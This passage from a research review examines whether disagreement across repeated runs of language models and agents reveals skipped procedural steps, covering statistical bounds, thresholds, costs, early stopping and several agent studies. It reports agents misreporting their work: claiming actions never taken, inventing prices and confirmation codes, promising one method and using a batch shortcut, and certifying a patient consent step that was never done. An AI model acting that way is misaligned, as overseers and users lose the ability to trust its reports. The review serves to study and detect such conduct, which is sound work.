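For δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.78 at three runs, 0.43 at ten and 0.30 at twenty. Mehta calls the value at three runs vacuous and considers the bound informative from about twenty runs. The bound is still loose at that point. After ten identical answers, it guarantees only that the most probable answer has a probability of at least 0.57, whereas the direct calculation gives a minimum of 0.72. Reducing the margin to 0.1 requires 185 runs.

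The proof also has a gap because it applies Hoeffding's inequality to one answer fixed in advance, while the agreement score uses whichever answer was most common. The inequality limits how far an observed share is likely to differ from the true probability. Using the most common answer biases the score upward in small samples. If a model guesses evenly among four answers, each answer's true probability is 0.25, but the average agreement score is 0.56 with three runs and 0.42 with ten.

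One fix is to choose the answer from a first batch of runs and measure its share in a second. Another is to use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers every possible answer at once but doubles the margin, to 0.86 at ten runs and 0.61 at twenty. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *CITE*, where they used a stricter statistical test. Their guarantee holds only for an answer named beforehand, and they write that extending it to the most common answer observed would require a further correction. Mehta's measured accuracies don't depend on the bound, so the problem doesn't affect them.

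### Setting the threshold

The threshold is the amount of disagreement between runs at which the tester treats a task as a likely guess. In an invented example, a tester runs each of 1,000 tasks ten times. The model follows the procedure on 900 tasks, with a 1% chance of a slip in each run. It guesses on the other 100, giving its most common answer 70% of the time and one of many others the rest of the time.

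| Rule | Guesses missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a task if any run dissents | 3 | 86 |
| Flag a task if two or more runs dissent | 15 | 4 |

If a false alarm costs €5 of someone's time, the stricter rule in the first row is better when a missed guess costs more than about €34. Below that, the second rule is better. In general, a tester should flag a task when

probability of guessing > F ÷ (F + M)

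where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A task with exactly one dissenting run has a 13% probability of being a guess in this example, and €5 ÷ (€5 + €34) is also 13%.

The same formula shows when the test isn't worth running. In the first invented example in this report, agreement between five runs still left a 24% probability that the model had guessed. If a miss costs €100 and a check costs €5, the tester should check any task where that probability is above 4.8%. The tester would then check every task whether or not the runs agreed, so the five runs wouldn't affect the decision.

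A tester can estimate the false-alarm rate from the baseline. If 3 of 100 control inputs have at least one dissenting run, a rule that flags any dissent has a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Small control sets give only a rough estimate. A tester needs 59 control inputs with no false alarms to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

The miss rate is harder to measure because it depends on how the model guesses. The best evidence comes from runs whose traces show a skipped step. Without such runs, a tester can choose an acceptable false-alarm rate but can't know how many guesses will pass the test. A threshold meant to pick out correct answers also needs examples with known answers, because extra votes also strengthen support for a wrong answer when the model favours it, as *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*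 (2026) proves.

### Reading error against coverage

When labelled answers are available, a plot of error against coverage shows the effect of each threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and error is the share of those answers that are wrong. A stricter threshold reduces coverage and, if the signal is useful, also reduces error. Mehta's results for five runs give three points on each model's curve. The table shows accuracy, which is 100% minus the error, with coverage in brackets.

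| Model | All five agree | At least four agree | At least three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.4% (55.4%) | 87.8% (67.3%) | 85.2% (82.5%) |
| GPT-5 | 90.2% (48.1%) | 86.9% (62.3%) | 84.1% (75.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7% (44.2%) | 86.7% (63.8%) | 83.6% (80.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% (58.4%) | 72.4% (71.6%) | 71.6% (83.2%) |

Comparing neighbouring points on a model's curve shows how many right answers a stricter threshold loses for each wrong one it avoids. Requiring five matching answers from GPT-5 instead of four leaves about 14 more questions in every 100 unanswered, of which it would have answered about 11 correctly and 3 wrongly. The stricter rule is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong answer is worth losing about three right ones. For Claude, the same change loses between five and six right answers for each wrong one it avoids. Gemini's curve is almost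 flat, so a stricter threshold discards many answers without making the rest much more reliable.

An agreement score is not the probability of being right. Mehta found that the average gap between agreement and accuracy ranged from 9 percentage points for Llama to 17 for Gemini.

Mehta also compared a split-conformal method, which uses labelled tasks to choose a threshold, with the rule that all runs must agree. Each of 500 random splits used 70% of the tasks to set the threshold and the other 30% to test it. The two approaches gave similar results, and Mehta concludes that agreement makes a separate labelled set unnecessary. The rule can be applied without labels, but labels are still needed to measure its accuracy, which varies by model. When all five runs agreed, GPT-5 was 90% accurate and Gemini was 74% accurate.

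### Testing many tasks at once

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one task can produce many false alarms across a large set of tasks. At a rate of 5%, a tester who checks 20 tasks has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model follows the procedure every time. Across 1,000 tasks, the tester should expect 50 false alarms.

False alarms make up the largest share of all alarms when guessing is rare. Suppose the model guesses on 20 of 1,000 tasks, and the test flags 70% of guesses and 5% of the rest. It will flag 14 guesses and 49 tasks on which the model did the work, so 78% of the alarms will be false.

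The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tasks. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 1,000 tasks below 5%, the rate for each task must be at most 0.005%. With ten runs and a 1% slip rate, the tester could then flag a task only if at least four runs dissented. That would catch only about 35% of the 70% guesses in the earlier example, compared with 85% when two dissenting runs are enough.

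It is usually better to accept some false alarms at first and repeat the flagged tasks with fresh runs. If the 50 false alarms came from random slips, only two or three of those tasks would show disagreement again. But an ambiguous instruction would keep producing disagreement, so someone should read the tasks that fail twice. The second result should use only the new runs, because the tester selected the old ones for their disagreement.

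### What "cheap" means

Repeating a task multiplies its running cost, although researchers often call the test cheap because it requires no training or access to the model's internals. Mehta estimates that three runs on a HotpotQA question cost $0.03 to $0.15, or 1 to 5 cents each. At that rate, going from one run to ten on each of 1,000 questions adds $90 to $450. This is cheap compared with having a person spend ten minutes checking each answer, but expensive if a wrong answer does little harm.

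Long agent tasks cost much more per run. The HotpotQA runs averaged about five steps, while Gemini's runs on programming tasks averaged 82. At the same prices, an 82-step run would cost $0.16 to $0.82 if cost rose in proportion to the number of steps. But an agent resends the conversation at every step, so if each step adds the same amount of text, the model processes about 227 times as much text in 82 steps as in five. That would raise the cost of a run to between $2.30 and $11.

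Services usually charge less for cached text, so the real cost is probably between these estimates. Nine extra runs on each of 1,000 long tasks would then cost about $1,500 to $100,000.

Re-running the whole task may also be less informative, because longer runs are more likely to contain a slip. If the model slips on 1% of steps, 56% of 82-step runs will contain at least one slip. Saving the state just before an important step and repeating only that step takes less compute, and the result is easier to interpret.

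### Stopping early

If any disagreement counts as an alarm, the tester can stop as soon as two answers differ and get the same result as from all ten runs. This takes 2.3 runs on average when the model guesses evenly among four answers, and 6.6 when it guesses between two answers with 90/10 odds. Stopping early saves almost no runs when the model follows the procedure, because its answers rarely differ.

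Most published methods stop sampling when the answers agree, because their purpose is to find the most common answer. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which estimates the probability that the leading answer really is more common than the runner-up and stops when that probability is high enough. According to *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), Adaptive-Consistency reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 7.9 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%.

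After k identical answers, the rule's estimate is 1 − 0.5^(k+1), so with a 95% threshold it stops after four. Four answers may be enough for a vote, but a model that guesses between two answers, choosing one 90% of the time, will give four identical answers 66% of the time. A tester who adopts such a rule to save money will therefore miss most guesses of this kind.

The rule's accuracy can also differ from its stated confidence. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) reports a simulation of a model with eight possible answers, the most common of which had a probability of 50%. With a target of 70% confidence, the standard rule stopped after one sample and identified the most common answer only half the time. With a target of 95%, it was right 99.5% of the time but used 24.6 samples on average, about twice as many as necessary.

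Huang and colleagues' method uses past data on similar questions, which it needs to learn how the model usually spreads its answers. On a set of commonsense questions, it used 1 to 9 samples on average, depending on the model and the target, compared with 5 to 12 for the standard rule. For two of the three models, it met the 95% target with a single sample per question. That is efficient for answering questions, but a single run can't reveal disagreement between runs.

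*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) combines the answers with the model's confidence in each one, mostly calculated from token probabilities. Across five reasoning tests, its most efficient practical version averaged 6.7 calls instead of 16. Adaptive-Consistency averaged 8.6, and a rule that stops when a short series of answers agrees averaged 9.1. All three lost about two percentage points of accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They also have to make their calls one after another, so they may take longer than a fixed set of 16 calls run in parallel.

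Checking the results after every run raises the risk of error, because each check is another chance to stop on a misleading streak. Ota and colleagues' method keeps the error rate below a chosen limit however often the tester checks. It needed about 12 samples on average for emergency-room cases where the model's answers varied little, but about 234 in a simulation with more varied answers. The method certifies that an answer is the model's most common one, but that answer may still be incorrect.

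Another approach is to stop a single run early. A program repeatedly prompts the model for its current answer and ends the reasoning when these answers agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 such rules in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, and none met the standards for safety and savings that they had set in advance. One rule saved 32% of the tokens, but about 11% of its stops fell on an answer that the model would later have changed. Requiring longer agreement reduced this to about 7%, but also reduced the saving to 8%. Stopping early may also cut off the procedural steps that the tester wants to check.

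### Estimating semantic entropy from fewer answers

Researchers usually estimate semantic entropy, the spread of answers over groups with the same meaning, from about ten samples. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, showed that the count-based estimate tends to be too low with so few samples, because they miss some of the meanings the model could produce. *SENECA* (2026) also notes that many entropy estimates have large errors in small samples.

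The number of meanings that appear only once is a rough guide to how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 1 minus their number divided by the number of samples. In the earlier contract example, the ten answers formed groups of six, three and one, so the estimated coverage is 0.9. A standard correction then raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06. McCabe and colleagues' version of the correction reduced the error further and needs no extra runs. But if all ten answers have the same meaning, no meaning appears only once, so the estimated coverage is 1 and the correction changes nothing.

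*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) takes a Bayesian approach. The method starts with a probability distribution over how many different meanings a question's answers are likely to have, and updates it after each answer. It also uses the probability of each answer's exact wording, because a meaning must be at least as probable as the wordings already seen for it. It keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples. The inequality in the paper's printed stopping condition is the wrong way round.

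Ciosek and colleagues' method detected wrong answers as well as standard semantic entropy with only 59% as many samples, or about six instead of ten. The advantage was greatest with very few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the method's AUROC was 0.737 with two samples, compared with 0.670 for the version based on counts. With five samples, it was 0.763, compared with 0.734. But the method requires output probabilities, which many services don't provide, and a set of training questions, of which Ciosek and colleagues used 200.

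### Predicting disagreement from one run

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to avoid repeated runs. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether semantic entropy would be high or low. To create the training data, they sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the entropy. After training, the probe needs only one run. It can also predict before the model writes its first word, although slightly less accurately.

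Using a probe on the model's internals to predict entropy adds almost no computation, whereas repeated sampling adds between five and ten times that of an ordinary answer. The probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They were worse than repeated sampling at detecting wrong answers, and they require access to the model's internals. They also predict disagreement without observing it, so a probe can't confirm that two runs would differ. One sensible use is to choose which tasks to run repeatedly.

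For long agent tasks, a tester could instead compare only the beginnings of the runs, but this makes sense only when the required step comes at the start, such as an identity check that the agent must make before doing anything else. Ten runs of two steps each take 20 steps, while ten complete runs of 82 steps take 820. However, agreement at the second step predicted errors barely better than chance in Mehta's experiment.

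## Whether disagreement tracks skipped steps

Mehta's experiment, like most of the others so far, tests whether disagreement between runs tracks wrong answers. Someone who re-runs a task to find out whether a model followed a procedure needs to know whether disagreement tracks skipped steps instead. Testing this requires several runs on each input, a score for how much the results differ, and a separate check of every run against the required steps. No published study seems to combine all three, though the literature on agents is growing too fast to be sure.

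*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* comes close, but its measures of consistency and correctness both depend on the same tool calls.

*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for 20,400 trials of whether coding agents open a relevant "skill", a file containing a procedure. An agent sees only the skill's name and description until it opens the file, so if it never does, it can't be following the instructions inside. Repeating identical trials 10 or 60 times will show how reliably agents open the file. If a job needs four skills and the agent opens each with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, it opens all four only 13% of the time. The trials will not show whether agents that don't open the file give more varied answers.

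For now, the evidence comes from studies that recorded the steps for some other purpose.

### Correct answers without the procedure

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested whether models follow a procedure better when they receive it one step at a time. They used 13 procedures from SOP-Bench, a public collection of business procedures that human experts wrote for work such as classifying dangerous goods and detecting referral fraud. Each procedure names tools to call, and the tools return prepared results. They ran 15,475 trials across four open-weight models.

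The model received the same procedures in two conditions. In one, its standing instructions contained the whole procedure from the start. In the other, a server gave it one step at a time and released the next only after the model reported finishing the current one.

Schabert and Peters counted a run as adherent if the model called at least half of the tools the task was expected to need. They classed correct answers from the other runs as ungrounded. Their introduction describes ungrounded answers as produced without a single prescribed tool, but the measure also includes correct answers from runs in which the model called some of the tools but fewer than half.

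The table shows results for models that received the whole procedure at once. The last column covers one procedure, "know your business", in which the model must verify a company before accepting it as a client. The other columns pool 12 procedures, because the measure of adherence did not work for the thirteenth.

| Model | Adherent runs | Ungrounded answers, share of all runs | Ungrounded answers, share of correct answers | The same share for business verification |
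|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 4.5% | 6.8% | 44% (22 of 50) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 49% (36 of 73) |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 31% (20 of 65) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 48% (34 of 71) |

Step-by-step delivery reduced ungrounded answers to 0.2–0.3% of runs. On business verification, Ministral still gave three ungrounded answers and the other models gave none. DeepSeek's correct answers on that procedure fell from 73 to 35 out of 90, but only 37 of the original 73 came from adherent runs, so nearly all of the lost answers were ones DeepSeek had reached without most of the checks.

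Comparing answers from repeated runs will not expose ungrounded ones, because correct answers agree however the model reached them. In the travel-claim example, the run that skipped the exchange-rate step returned the same €184 as the others.

Skipped steps can cause disagreement only when they sometimes lead to a different answer. Schabert and Peters' figures imply that non-adherent runs were right 19% of the time for Ministral, 23% for DeepSeek, 26% for GLM and 42% for Kimi, while adherent runs were right 80% to 92% of the time. Most runs that skipped the tools therefore ended in a wrong answer, and repeating them might have revealed many of these errors if the wrong answers varied. Skipping may have caused only part of this gap, since the models tended to abandon the procedure on harder tasks. Kimi adhered most often and was also the most likely to be right when it did not adhere.

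Clearer instructions can make this problem worse. In a preliminary experiment with DeepSeek, Schabert and Peters compared the original procedures with versions they had rewritten to specify the tool for each step, the decision thresholds and how to handle unusual cases. Accuracy rose from 61% to 83%, but the ungrounded share of correct answers also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. They explain that a precise procedure lets the model infer the answer without calling the tools. Removing ambiguity is still worthwhile, because accuracy in adherent runs rose by 17.8 points. But if disagreement disappears after a tester rewrites an instruction, that doesn't show that the model has started to follow it.

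They excluded a fourteenth procedure, for inspecting warehouse packages, because one of its tools was faulty. The tool decided whether a barcode matched by checking whether the order number was even, and its result contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 tasks. A model that relied on the tool could not score more than 58.7%. When DeepSeek received the procedure one step at a time, it used the tool as instructed and scored 45%. When it received the whole procedure at once, it read the barcode result from the input data instead and scored 57%. The tool would have returned the same wrong value every time, so runs that followed the procedure could easily have agreed on a wrong answer.

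### Following the steps along different paths

Schabert and Peters also measured path consistency, the share of adherent runs that followed the most common sequence of tool calls. They calculated it for each procedure and averaged the results.

| Model | Adherence, all at once | Adherence, step by step | Most common path, all at once | Most common path, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 53% | 58% |
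| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 65% | 78% |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 70% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 74% | 79% |

When the four models received the whole procedure at once, their ranking by how often they adhered to it matched their ranking by how consistent their paths were. This is some evidence that adherence and consistency are related.

Ministral's results show that adherence can rise without a clear rise in agreement between runs. Step-by-step delivery raised its adherence by 19 points, but the share of runs on the most common path rose by only 5 points, which could be chance. With step-by-step delivery, Ministral's adherence was almost the same as Kimi's when Kimi received the whole procedure at once, yet 58% of Ministral's runs followed the most common path, compared with 74% of Kimi's. Someone who judged adherence from the variety of paths would have rated Ministral much too low.

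The number of different paths Ministral took also rose by 47%. Some increase is expected because more of its runs counted as adherent, and each additional run could take a new path. Schabert and Peters attribute the variety to changes in the order of calls, mostly in procedures with branches.

A model can follow a branching procedure correctly and still take different paths on different inputs. If a procedure tells the model to refund damaged items but escalate suspected fraud, the two kinds of case should lead to different tool calls. On the customer-service and email procedures, only 21% to 37% of runs followed the most common path. On procedures with a fixed sequence, the larger models followed the most common path in 97% to 100% of runs with step-by-step delivery. Different paths are evidence of a problem only if the inputs should have led to the same branch, and the simplest way to ensure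 this is to repeat one input.

Schabert and Peters ran each model once on each task in each condition, so their measure of path consistency compares different tasks under the same procedure. It doesn't measure output variance, and it can't show whether Ministral would have taken a different path on a second attempt at the same task.

Their definition of adherence is also lenient, because it ignores the order of calls, their inputs and whether the model used the results. When they required every expected tool instead of half, step-by-step delivery lowered adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. For two of the branching procedures, they based the list of expected tools on what most of the correct runs had called when given the whole procedure, so the list would omit any tool that most of those runs skipped. Some of the fall in ungrounded answers also results from the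 design, because the server withholds each step until the model reports that it has finished the previous one.

Step-by-step delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per run. It made little difference to Ministral's overall accuracy but lowered that of the three larger models by 2.5 to 4.7 points.

Even a complete list of tool calls would not show that a model used what the tools returned. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an experiment with three agents and 43 cases in which the researchers withheld one record that was decisive for whether to act. This made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have returned the missing record, so a measure based on tool names would have counted that step as done.

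### Decisions and lookups in repeated runs

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) did repeat identical inputs, and compared both the agents' decisions and the tools they called. The study covers 2,957 runs on two invented finance tasks. In one, an agent investigates a transaction alert and can check a sanctions list, a customer profile and a risk score. In the other, it decides what to do about a faulty data record. The table shows the percentage of cases in which all runs matched.

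| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same sequence of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3, alerts, text only | 8 | 100% | 100% (none) | 100% (none) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data records | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |

Granite and Qwen both repeated their decision in every run on all 50 alerts. Qwen used the tools, but Granite, a text-only comparison, called no tool in any of its 400 runs and so never looked at the sanctions list. A tester who saw only the decisions could not have told the two models apart.

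Some of this agreement may not come from the models. When the program could not find a decision in a reply, it recorded the last option on the list, which was "investigate" for alerts. The logs do not show how often this happened. Granite and Qwen also ran at temperature 0, which makes agreement less informative.

Decisions sometimes changed between runs even though the agent used the same set of tools every time. This happened on nine of the 50 alerts with Claude Sonnet 4 and on seven with GPT-OSS. A lookup made in one run and skipped in another cannot explain these disagreements. The agent may have called a tool with different inputs, which the comparison did not cover, or drawn a different conclusion from the same information. If the procedure had required only those lookups, a tester who treated disagreement as a sign of a skipped lookup would have raised 16 false alarms.

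On the data records, Claude's decisions matched in 84% of cases but the set of tools it called matched in only 56%, so in at least 28% of cases it reached the same decision with different tools. In all three runs, Claude decided to quarantine a record with a negative trade price, but it called the tool that escalates to a human in only one. If the procedure had required escalation, comparing only the decisions would have missed two violations.

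Khatchadourian did not score the runs against a list of required steps, so the study can't show how often disagreement detects skipped steps. It does show that decisions can differ when runs use the same tools and match when they use different ones, and that neither case is rare.

### Violations that recur

Some studies both repeat runs and record broken rules. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) has 47 simulations built from real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care. For example, the agent may have to find out which insurer pays for a walker and then order it. A program checks whether the agent has the patient's permission for each protected action, whether it has confirmed the facts it uses, and whether it does anything prohibited.

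Fourteen models attempted each case three times. They achieved all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those successful runs (28%). Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%.

These violations tended to recur. Of the 658 combinations of model and case, 256 had a permission violation in at least one of the three runs, and 68% of those had one in two or three runs. If violations had been equally likely in every combination, that figure would have been only about 16%. The 68% includes combinations with a violation in just two runs, where comparing the runs might reveal the problem. Vasudevan and colleagues do not report how many had a violation in all three.

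In seven of the hard cases, agents broke a rule in all 52 runs that achieved every outcome. In one of these cases, which involved a patient who wanted a mobility scooter, all 16 successful runs included the same false statement on a consent form. In the run that Vasudevan and colleagues examine in detail, Claude Opus 5 certified that the patient had reviewed when the consent would end and how to revoke it, although it had never asked him. Another run of the same case would probably have had the same outcome and the same violation.

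The violations do not look like attempts to save effort. Successful runs that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that did not. Within the same model and case, the difference was six steps. Agents opened a guide to obtaining consent in 76% of runs. They still committed a permission violation in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the rest.

Much of the difficulty was in working out what to do. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified sequence of steps for each case, the share of runs that achieved the outcomes without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. Agents may therefore break far fewer rules when a procedure spells out every step, and the re-run test is meant for such procedures.

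In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined three models that each attempted the customer-service tasks in τ-bench four times. They found that between 27% and 78% of successful runs involved a violation, depending on the model and the type of task. They define violations broadly, to include misstating a policy or leaving a customer's question unanswered. GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the models tested, but the researchers reviewed 131 of the successes it had marked as flawed and agreed with about 94% of its decisions.

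Their results also show that a model can succeed in every run and still break rules. GPT-5 succeeded in all four runs on 58% of retail tasks, but did so without any violations on only 24%. So on 34% of the tasks, every run succeeded but at least one broke a rule. That is 59% of the tasks on which GPT-5 succeeded in all four runs. For Mistral-Large-3, the figure is 93%.

Disagreement could still be a useful warning. To find out, we would need to know whether violations were more common on tasks where the results varied, which neither Cao and colleagues nor Vasudevan and colleagues report. Both already have the repeated runs and recorded violations to calculate this, so a direct test might not need new experiments.

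In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied models that promise to follow one method and then use another. In the main task, an agent had to check 50 files one at a time, but it also had a tool that could read them in a batch. In 60 sessions with the default wording, none of six models read the files individually. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read them individually in all ten of its sessions but used the batch tool every time. Shin also ran 45 sessions at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0, with the same result every time. Raising the temperature to look for disagreement between runs would not have revealed this shortcut.

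The claim that all six models ignore such instructions is less well supported. Shin gives the default wording as "check these files", so it isn't clear how explicitly the models were told to read them individually. When the prompt forbade batch reading, four of the models complied in at least 90% of cases, while Llama 3.3 70B complied in 10% and GPT-4o in none.

Compliance also depended heavily on the task. When told to, the models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time, but they masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time, even though no batch tool was available as a shortcut. Shin argues that training rewards models for text that people can see, which would favour written reasons over an invisible masking step. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it directly.

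Reading the replies did little to reveal what the models had done. Nine people judged a set of sessions from the text alone. By majority vote, they correctly identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the instructions.

Kanagawa (2026), in *Deterministic Compliance Failures in Large Language Models*, found a recurring error in a much smaller test. He asked six models to carry out a control algorithm from 1987 by looking up values in tables. At one step, the table gave two labels a weight of 0.9 and a third a weight of 0, and the free version of ChatGPT chose the third. In a second attempt it chose the same label, this time after giving its weight as 1.0. Four test cases are too few to support Kanagawa's conclusion that the architecture of language models makes most of them unfit for such work. They do show that a model can repeat a wrong step while changing its justification,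 so varied explanations don't mean that the choice varies.

### Failing to carry out a calculation

A model can also attempt every step and still fail. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested this with arithmetic procedures that leave no choices open. Each procedure starts with two numbers, and its steps calculate new values from earlier ones. For example, the first step might add the two numbers and the next subtract the second number from that sum. The model has to carry out every step and return the last value.

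The benchmark contains 55,000 of these problems, and Panda and colleagues gave them to 15 models that anyone can download. Average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures with five steps to 20% on procedures with 95 steps. Ten models wrote out intermediate values often enough for the researchers to check each step. The researchers counted a step as correct if the model had applied the right operation to its own earlier values, so one mistake did not make all later steps wrong. The share of steps these models completed before their first error fell from 89% to 28%.

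Most first errors were arithmetic errors. Errors such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step made up 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures and 36.3% in the longest. If someone re-ran these tasks with sampling on, an arithmetic error could change the final number just as a skipped step could, so disagreement between runs would not distinguish the two.

Panda and colleagues ran each problem only once, at temperature 0, so they measured failure to execute the procedure but not variance between runs. They also did not test the leading commercial models, which may do much better.

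Their figures give another reason to make a control task as long as the real one, because error rates on short procedures don't carry over to long ones. Average accuracy was 63% over five steps and 20% over 95. If every step had the same chance of an error, 63% accuracy over five steps would imply an error rate of 8.8% per step and an accuracy of about 0.02% over 95 steps. The average combines very different models, including two that were almost always wrong at any length. It also counts replies with no readable answer as wrong, and these made up 43% of the wrong answers on the longest procedures.

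Seven of the ten models each reached a correct final answer despite a wrong intermediate step on 12% to 20% of all problems. Not all of these are cases of a model finding the answer some other way. The check allowed an error of only 0.1%, and when Panda and colleagues relaxed this to 1%, the share of steps that Magistral completed before its first error rose from 52% to 85%. They also used the first value that the model wrote for each step, so they could have missed a later correction.

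A list of numbered steps is weak evidence that the model did the work. Among outputs with the right number of steps, only 36.9% had every step correct, and 8.8% contained values for fewer than half of the steps. Some models copied out the procedure without calculating anything. The most accurate model overall, gpt-oss-120b, showed intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs, so its text usually didn't show how it had reached the answer.

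### Invented results

An agent may also report the result of a step it never carried out. Cao and colleagues checked for this by comparing what the agent claimed to have done with the actions in its trace, and the information it gave the customer with what the tools had returned.

GPT-5's claims did not match its actions in 1% of its retail runs and 7% of its airline runs. For Mistral-Large-3, the figures were 7% and 21%. GPT-5 tended to promise to make a change after the customer confirmed it, then never call the tool. Mistral also misreported data in 41% of its retail runs and 55% of its airline runs. These errors included invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details, as well as miscalculated refunds.

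Re-running a task is probably more likely to expose an invented result when many different results are plausible. An agent that invents a six-character confirmation code is unlikely to produce the same one twice, but the message "your booking has been changed" will look much the same in every run, whether or not the agent changed anything.

The same reasoning applies to a model that reports the output of code it never ran. Its invented outputs will tend to differ across runs if the program should print a long, unpredictable number, and to match if it should print "all tests passed". Cao and colleagues did not compare invented results across runs, so this remains a prediction.

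### Scoring a text with a rubric

When a model scores an essay against a written rubric, it may not call any tools, which leaves no trace of whether it applied the criteria. Comparing total scores from repeated runs can mislead in both directions. Suppose a rubric has four criteria worth up to five points each, and one run awards 5, 4, 3 and 2 while another awards 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both totals are 14, although the runs disagree on every criterion. Totals of 14 and 15, on the other hand, may differ only because of one borderline judgement by a model that applied the whole rubric carefully.

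A model's scores can also match across runs because it uses only a small part of the scale. If a model ignores the text and gives a 4 out of 5 in 80% of runs, a 3 in 10% and a 5 in 10%, two of its scores will match 66% of the time, whether they are for the same essay or different ones. The match rate between different essays is therefore the baseline for judging agreement on a single essay.

Zhu and Zhang's judge shows that such scoring can be unstable, but they measured only whether its replies matched and did not check whether it had applied its criteria.

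## When a model agrees with itself without following the procedure

A model that gives almost every essay a 4 out of 5 will agree with itself whether or not it reads the essays. Guesses can be stable for several other reasons, and the answers alone often don't show which one applies.

### Why a guess can be stable

The simplest case is a memorised answer. Suppose a tester tells a model to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one at a time. The total, 5,050, appears in many textbooks, so the model can return it in every run without adding. That would be an ungrounded answer, like those Schabert and Peters counted. If the tester changes a detail in a well-known puzzle, a model that has memorised the original solution may repeat it just as consistently, even though it no longer fits the puzzle.

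A model can also give a default, a typical value, regardless of the input. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nearly the same insulin sensitivity for three different people, which looks like a default, and Claude's 28 g for the cheese sandwich may be another.

Some shortcuts use the input but ignore part of it. For example, a contract might set a notice period of 30 days on its first page and change it to 60 days in an amendment on page 40. The procedure requires checking the amendments, but a model that relies only on the first page will answer "30 days" every time.

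With multiple-choice questions, a model may favour an option because of its position. If it tends to choose B when it doesn't know the answer, and the options are in the same order on every run, its guesses will agree.

Misconceptions are another source of stable errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a model that repeatedly named aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal. The correct answer is magnesium, but many blogs and informal articles say aluminium. Another repeated error was the claim that a new moon appears when the Earth is between the moon and the sun. The moon is actually full then. Tan and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they offer these explanations only as possibilities.

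Finally, training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer. After learning from large amounts of text, most models are trained further, often on people's ratings of their replies. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, notes that this further training can make a model repeat one answer more often without making that answer more likely to be right. OpenAI reported a related side effect for GPT-4 in 2023. Ding did not test whether such training caused the results described below. Li and colleagues' retraining on varied wordings aimed for the opposite effect and made wrong answers easier to detect.

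A high probability for a model's final answer in one run is poor evidence that other runs would give the same answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 198 difficult science questions, 64 times each, and compared the probabilities of the answer letters after it had written out its reasoning. Even in runs where its answer differed from the most common one, the chosen letter was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next. The reasoning had practically settled the answer by then, so the variation between runs must have arisen earlier.

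### Ding's audit

Ding tested how well agreement predicts correctness, using answers that 53 students had collected for a graduate computer science course. The students tested three of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models from 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each student asked a question 50 times at temperature 1, and several students often tested the same question with their own prompts. This produced 265,000 answers to 394 questions, in 5,300 sets of 50.

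For each set, Ding compared the agreement score with whether the most common answer was right. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and subject, the rank correlation between the two was 0.20 to 0.38 for science and 0.31 to 0.59 for mathematics, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

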